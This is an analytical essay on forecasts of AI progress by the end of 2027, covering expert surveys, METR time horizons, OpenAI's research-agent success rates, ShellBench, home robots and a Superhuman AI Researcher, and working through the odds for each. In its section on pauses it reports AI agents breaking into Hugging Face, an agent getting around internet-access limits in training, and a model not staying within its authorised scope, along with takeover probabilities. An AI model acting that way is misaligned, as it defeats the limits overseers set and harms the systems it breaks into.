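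Wesney also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers collectively gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey is unusual in giving a direct figure for 2027, but the forecast has not been updated in three years and may be out of date.

Paul Christiano gave a much higher number in November. He helped invent a widely used method of training chatbots with human ratings, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. Patel, who interviewed him, summarises his view as a one-in-three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". That year ends shortly before the end of 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces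 both that summary and Christiano's own description of systems "much better than humans at almost everything".

Some reports also attribute a figure of 50% to Christiano. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), this is the chance that AI takes over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can, not the chance that superintelligence will arrive by a given date.

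Christiano argues that AI research could soon see a surge like the one mathematics saw in October. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But machine learning also gets far more investment. Like Patel's, his argument depends on AI research being nearly as easy to check as mathematics.

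Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he worries that some people now treat its arrival that year as the baseline. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, all consider a Superhuman AI Researcher more likely than not in 2027.

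The AI Futures Project had already moved its dates several times in 2026. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. It moved to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project, and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median moved in the same months, from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. Repeated moves in one direction can mean that forecasters underreact to news. Two moves each are too few to show that Kokotajlo and Lifland do this, but Mowshowitz thinks many people's November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update.

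*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, by the sceptic Marcus, predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own grading, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. That is a good record, but at least one of them was that AGI would not arrive that year, and predictions of no dramatic change usually come true. He also noted that the best system had completed at most four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage, and perhaps none. He wrote this before the 2026 models were released, so it is now weak evidence about how the bet will end.

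Other sceptics make claims that are unlikely to be settled by the end of 2027. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the study of agents' reliability, expects AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt any general technology. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. An AI that proved more theorems in 2027 would not refute either of them, but one that could run a company's research without people would seriously challenge LeCun's view.

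### How definitions widen the gap

The main forecasts concern quite different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most panellists agree that a commercial system beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes a short Turing test, two written tests and a video game | Median August 2028 |
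| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes harder tests and assembles a model car | Median October 2032 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Marcus | AGI | Not in 2026 or 2027 |

Suppose that in December 2027 one company has an internal system that does AI research better than the company's whole staff. The system is not for sale, nobody has tried it on a model car, and it still can't edit Patel's videos to his taste. Mowshowitz's event would have happened, but neither the panel's nor Metaculus's "general" milestone would have been met. Marcus could reasonably say that AGI had not arrived, even if all of them agreed on every fact about the system.

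Different definitions can't explain all of the gap, though. Christiano's superintelligence would be more capable than the panel's AGI, yet he gives it a one-in-three chance within a year, while the panel's answers imply a few percent for AGI. The panel also requires a commercial product and a majority vote, which could add some delay but hardly decades. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement, mostly about whether AI will soon speed up its own development, and from six months of news that the panel had not seen.

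One of the State of AI Report's nine new predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." By the report's own rules, a prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. This one has no threshold, and almost everyone in the table defines AGI differently, so the authors could defend grading it a hit, a partial or a miss. The deadline is also uncertain. The 2026 edition came out before the American elections in November, and if the next one follows the same schedule, its authors will have to grade the prediction before 2027 is over.

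Two other predictions on the State of AI Report's list would be far more informative. One is that an agent will fail half as often at unfamiliar tasks after a month of working for customers, with no change to its underlying model. This would test whether agents can learn on the job, an ability Patel thinks they lack. The other is that an autonomous AI team that sets its own agenda will beat human-led research on models when both have equal time and computing power. Such a team would be close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a grader could at least say what evidence would count.

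AI company leaders have also often given vague dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that in January 2025 they saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and lists "unclear definition" as a weakness. FutureSearch avoids this problem by comparing only researchers whose definitions of AGI overlap, roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It also tracks how each forecast changes over time, which shows whether forecasters have changed their minds or are just forecasting something different.

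### Pauses, withheld models and shortages

Several of these forecasts hold only if nobody deliberately slows AI development, but companies did so in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

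OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it had paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and METR's trend that month showed no sign of a slowdown.

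Longer pauses would reduce the forecast much more. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a two-month halt in all progress would reduce the horizon projected for the end of 2027 from 12 weeks to about 8, and a six-month halt would reduce it to about 4. A pause in training would probably reduce it less, because researchers could keep working on better methods.

A forecaster can deal with this by publishing two probabilities and the chance of a pause. Suppose an event has a 40% chance without a pause and 15% with one, and a pause has a 20% chance. The overall probability is

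$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 35\%$$

The forecast must also define a pause, for example as 90 days in which at least two of the three leading companies train no frontier model. Otherwise a forecaster who was wrong could blame the two weeks in August. Governments could also impose a halt. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* already includes the panel's forecast of when a major government will restrict a model's release.

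Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would count against a forecast about AI products but not one about what AI can do, because the model existed whether or not OpenAI sold it. Withheld models also make the public record a less reliable guide to AI capabilities. If companies keep their best systems internal in 2027, public benchmark scores could level off while capabilities keep growing.

Shortages of chips or power are the other common reason to expect a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of about 17% a year, while the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The chip stock can grow faster than data-centre capacity for a while, because newer chips do more work per watt and these centres also serve other customers,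 but it can't do so for many years.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff would delay their dates. Without the slowdown, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would have taken AI from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Accounting for it moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also guessed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If so, capabilities had improved rapidly without substantially larger training runs.

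METR saw no sign of such a limit at Anthropic, and a shortage is more likely to affect price and use first. In an interview reported by the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at about an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, although the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth. A company in that position may ration its best model or charge more for it, so a forecast that includes a cost limit could fail even if the model is capable enough.

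Unlike a deliberate pause, a shortage of chips or electricity should not void a forecast. The supply of both helps determine how fast AI improves, so anyone who gives a probability for the end of 2027 should already have accounted for a possible shortage.

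## Five forecasts for the end of 2027 assessed step by step

On the evidence so far, by the end of 2027 a model with a time horizon of four working weeks is more likely than not, and a robot that can do the chores in a stranger's house is very unlikely. The other three claims, about OpenAI's agents, ShellBench and a Superhuman AI Researcher, are harder to judge because each depends heavily on an assumption that outsiders can't yet check.

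### A procedure for judging a forecast

1. Fix the resolution criteria, including the date and the judge.
2. Find the nearest quantity that someone has already measured.
3. Project it to the end of 2027 at a fast rate and a slow one.
4. Adjust for differences between the test and the claim.
5. Compare the result with how similar forecasts have fared.
6. State a range of probabilities and the assumptions behind each end.
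7. Name a result that would change the range.

The fifth step, which forecasters call the outside view, starts from how often similar forecasts came true and leaves out the details of the case. For example, only two of the State of AI Report's ten predictions from 2025 were clear hits. If only clear hits count, that record gives a bold one-year prediction about AI a 20% chance. But with only ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The estimate also depends on which forecasts count as similar. Forecasts of scores on hard, checkable tests have often been too low, while forecasts of time saved at work have been too high, and a claim about agents doing research inside a company resembles both kinds.

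To combine several people's probabilities for the same event, a forecaster can average their odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 5% is odds of 1/19. For two forecasts, one multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts back to a probability:

$$o = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{19}\times 1} \approx 0.23 \qquad\qquad p = \frac{0.23}{1+0.23} \approx 19\%$$

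The ordinary average of 5% and 50% is 27.5%. If the lower forecast were 0.5%, the ordinary average would fall only to about 25%, but the odds average would fall to 7%. The larger drop seems right, since a forecaster needs much stronger evidence to say 0.5% than to say 5%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the odds average zero, however many other forecasters disagree.

The table applies this to two invented people, an optimist and a sceptic, who accept the same published measurements but make different assumptions about what those measurements mean and what comes next. These assumptions are judgements, and readers can redo the calculations with their own.

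| Claim for the end of 2027 | Sceptic | Optimist | Odds average | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model with a 160-hour time horizon | 45% | 81% | 65% | Is today's horizon really about 40 hours? |
| OpenAI's agents complete 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks | 10% | 73% | 35% | Will the recent pace continue? |
| Three successes in three on 90% of ShellBench | 3% | 25% | 9% | Does the grading allow such a score? |
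| Robot does chores in unseen homes 95% of the time | 1% | 10% | 3% | Do robots do as well there as on practised tasks? |
| Superhuman AI Researcher exists | 5% | 54% | 20% | Will AI's research judgement catch up? |

### A time horizon of 160 hours

For this claim to come true, METR must publish a 50% horizon of at least 160 hours, or four working weeks, for a model that any paying customer could use by 31 December 2027. METR has until the end of March 2028 to publish the figure, and must count a run as a failure if the model cheats.

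The starting point is the reported horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Naam describes Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This offers some support for the 40-hour figure, although converting an index score into hours presumably depends on METR's earlier data.

A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 490 hours by the end of 2027. Doubling every seven months would bring it to about 145 hours, just short of the claimed level. For the claim to hold, the horizon must double at least every 6.5 months.

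An error in the starting value would weaken the claim more than a moderate slowdown would. METR (2026) wrote of its older task suite that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon, and METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the figure for recent models by up to 35%. A 35% cut would put today's horizon at 26 hours, and the horizon would then have to double every five months for the claim to hold.

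METR must also be able to measure a horizon of 160 hours, which requires many tasks that take several weeks. The old suite had no task longer than 30 hours. Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. When METR did so in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Past forecasts of time horizons have been wrong in both directions. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario was much too fast, since it had AI completing software tasks by now that take people several months, while the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts were much too slow.

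The optimist gives a 90% chance that growth is sufficient and a 90% chance that METR publishes a usable figure, for 81% overall. The sceptic doubts the 40-hour figure and the supply of long tasks, and puts the same chances at 60% and 75%, for 45% overall. If the best horizon at the end of May 2027 is below about 75 hours, the claim will be behind schedule.

Marcus objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability at all, which is a good reason not to read the claim as a forecast about employment. METR, quoted in Transformer, adds that none of its original tasks involved working or competing with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource.

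### Four-to-eight-hour research tasks at OpenAI

This forecast is about OpenAI's published success rate for December 2027, calculated by a method comparable to the one in its November 2026 report. "Unaided" means that the researcher gives the agent a request and then doesn't intervene. If OpenAI stops publishing comparable figures, the forecast is void.

The rate rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. Continuing that rise in a straight line gives 79% at the end of 2027, but a few months later the same line would pass 100%. Log-odds avoid this problem. They are the natural logarithm of the odds:

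$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 20% has −1.39. When log-odds rise at a steady rate, the percentage rises quickly in the middle of the scale and slowly near the top, as benchmark scores tend to do.

In log-odds, 13% is −1.90 and 35% is −0.62, so the agents gained 1.28 in seven months. December 2027 is fourteen months after October 2026, or twice as long. At the same pace, the result is

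$$-0.62 + 2\times 1.28 = 1.94 \;\rightarrow\; 87\%$$

and at half the pace it is

$$-0.62 + 1.28 = 0.66 \;\rightarrow\; 66\%$$

To reach 80%, the agents have to keep up about 78% of their recent pace.

These calculations assume that researchers keep delegating the same kinds of task. Suppose 6 of the 22 percentage points came from easier requests, so that on a fixed set of tasks the agents improved only from 13% to 29%. Continuing at that slower pace from 35% would bring them to 80%, exactly the threshold. Requests could also become harder. If the agents reach 87% on October's mix of tasks, but 30% of requests in late 2027 are more ambitious tasks with a 50% success rate, the overall rate will be 76%, and the claim will fail even though the agents improved as much as the optimist expected.

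The mix almost certainly changed as use grew so quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agents' output for the typical research employee rose 124-fold between December and mid-August. TechRadar reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. If agents succeed more often partly because researchers spend more on each task, that part of the improvement can't continue for long, because fourteen more months of growth at 62% a month would bring the cost to about $2 million per researcher per day. However, researchers may have spent most of the extra money on running more tasks rather than on each task.

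Some requests are also impossible. If they make up a tenth of the total, the full-pace projection falls from 87% to 81%, and the agents must keep up 95% of their recent pace to reach the 80% threshold. If they make up a fifth, even a perfect agent would only just reach it.

The optimist expects the recent pace to continue and assumes that every request is possible. The sceptic expects half that pace and assumes that a tenth of requests are impossible. Both treat the future pace as a bell curve around their central guess, with a standard deviation of 35% of the recent pace. These assumptions give a probability of 73% for the optimist and 10% for the sceptic. A success rate below about 60% in May 2027 would mean that the agents are improving too slowly.

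### Three successes in three on ShellBench

For this forecast to come true, one model in one harness must pass all three attempts on at least 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks. Koc and colleagues have marked 20 tasks for public release, and a team at Google plans to support a leaderboard for them. Companies could train on those tasks, so a score on them alone won't count, and someone with access to the other 80 will have to run the test again.

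The best published ShellBench result is 54.7%, for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. ShellBench is too new to have a trend, so any projection has to use one from elsewhere. At the log-odds pace of OpenAI's research agents, the score would rise to 93% by the end of 2027, or to 80% at half that pace. Based on agents' ability alone, the claim looks possible.

The grading is a bigger obstacle. The 90 tasks that a language model judges have 721 criteria, about eight each, and a submission must meet all of its task's criteria. Submissions pass individual safety criteria 94% of the time. Suppose that rate holds for all criteria, and that a fifth of the judge's fails are mistakes, as human graders found in a sample. The judge would then wrongly fail about 1.2% of criteria, and a flawless agent's chance of passing all eight would be 0.988⁸, or 91%. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, the chance of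 passing three times is also 91%. If the mistakes are independent, it is 0.988²⁴, or 75%.

The other ten tasks use ordinary code tests. If the agent passes all ten, its total score will be between 77 and 92%, so the 90% in the claim may be close to or above the highest possible score. Faulty tests may have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified in the same way.

The optimist sees a 50% chance that the grading allows a 90% score, either because the judge makes few enough mistakes or because the team improves it. If so, the optimist sees a 50% chance that some agent is good enough to reach that score, partly because many failures come from easily corrected habits, such as not naming the files behind a recommendation. Multiplying the two gives 25%. The sceptic puts the same two chances at 20% and 15%, which gives 3%.

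The team could settle much of this disagreement without waiting for better agents. People could write a correct submission for each task, and the judge could grade each submission three times. If fewer than 90 submissions passed all three times, the claim would be nearly impossible to meet under the present grading.

### Chores in unseen homes

Suppose "household chores" means clearing a table, loading a dishwasher, folding a basket of laundry, making a bed and putting groceries away. An independent team takes one model of robot to fifty homes that its developer has never seen. In each home, the robot tries each chore once, without anyone steering it or stepping in, and has three times as long as a person would need. A 95% success rate allows 12 failures in 250 attempts. Requiring all five chores to succeed in 95% of homes would be much stricter, because the robot would need a success rate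 of about 99% on each chore.

There are two possible starting points. On real robots, the best policies succeed in about 82% of trials at tasks they have practised. On tasks they haven't practised, none of the general policies in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* succeeded more than 30% of the time. Going from 82% to 95% requires a gain of 1.4 in log-odds, which would take eight months at the pace of OpenAI's research agents. Going from 30% to 95% would take 21 months at that pace, and only thirteen remain until the end of 2027.

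Even that calculation is optimistic, because it starts from the best result on any task. There is also no reason to expect robots to improve as fast as software agents, which can practise in thousands of copies at once without damaging physical objects.

Self-driving cars are a reasonable comparison, since they also have to be reliable in places their developers don't control. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Home robots might take less than eleven years because they can work slowly and stop when unsure, but the comparison doesn't support a forecast of one year.

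The optimist gives a 25% chance that robots in unfamiliar homes will soon do about as well as they now do on practised tasks and, if they do, a 40% chance that they will then reach 95% success. The combined chance is 10%. The sceptic gives 5% and 20%, for a combined chance of 1%. Both combined estimates assume that someone runs the trial. If a robot succeeded more than 70% of the time without help in a smaller trial by mid-2027, that would be a good reason to raise both.

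### A Superhuman AI Researcher

Unreleased systems count toward this milestone. Because it depends on whether a company would prefer an all-AI research team, the resolution criteria need a judge, such as METR, with access to internal systems, and a deadline for the verdict, such as June 2028.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation a similar question about what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the headcount answer should be close to 100%, far above the 40% reported. However, the question was unusual and hypothetical, and there is no earlier survey to show a trend.

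The AI Futures Project's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In September the company said it had met an earlier goal, an automated research intern that can do well-defined work, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Yet in October its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Both can be true if the intern succeeds only some of the time or with human help. OpenAI could therefore announce its automated researcher early without having a system that meets this claim.

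The AI Futures Project's February date also depends on a strong assumption. Lifland and colleagues explain that in the median simulation behind it, AI already matched a typical researcher's taste in September 2026. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers who worked on pre-training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts don't refute the assumption, because a typical human researcher may not contribute a central idea to a new model either, but they make February look too early.

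Some recent forecasts in this area have underestimated the speedup from AI. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7. But METR may have attributed too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

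The range comes from three assumptions:

| Assumption | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes most of the recent acceleration | 40% | 80% |
| If so, its research judgement catches up with the best people's by the end of 2027 | 15% | 75% |
| No long pause or shortage of computing power prevents it | 80% | 90% |
| All three | 5% | 54% |

The estimate for research judgement affects the total most. If the sceptic accepted the optimist's 75% for it and changed nothing else, the sceptic's total would rise from 5% to 24%. Accepting the optimist's other two figures instead would raise it only to 11%.

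A deliberate pause is a real possibility. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says that it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely and that development should depend on keeping humans in control. A company that sincerely held this position might stop before it built a Superhuman AI Researcher.

Among the named forecasters, Lifland and colleagues give estimates close to the optimist's, and Mowshowitz's is slightly lower. Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance, which implies at least about the same chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher, since a superintelligence could also do AI research.

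A repeat of OpenAI's survey by the middle of 2027 would be valuable evidence. If researchers said they would give up most of their colleagues to keep their agents, and credited AI with most of the central ideas in their newest model, the sceptic's 15% for research judgement would be hard to defend.
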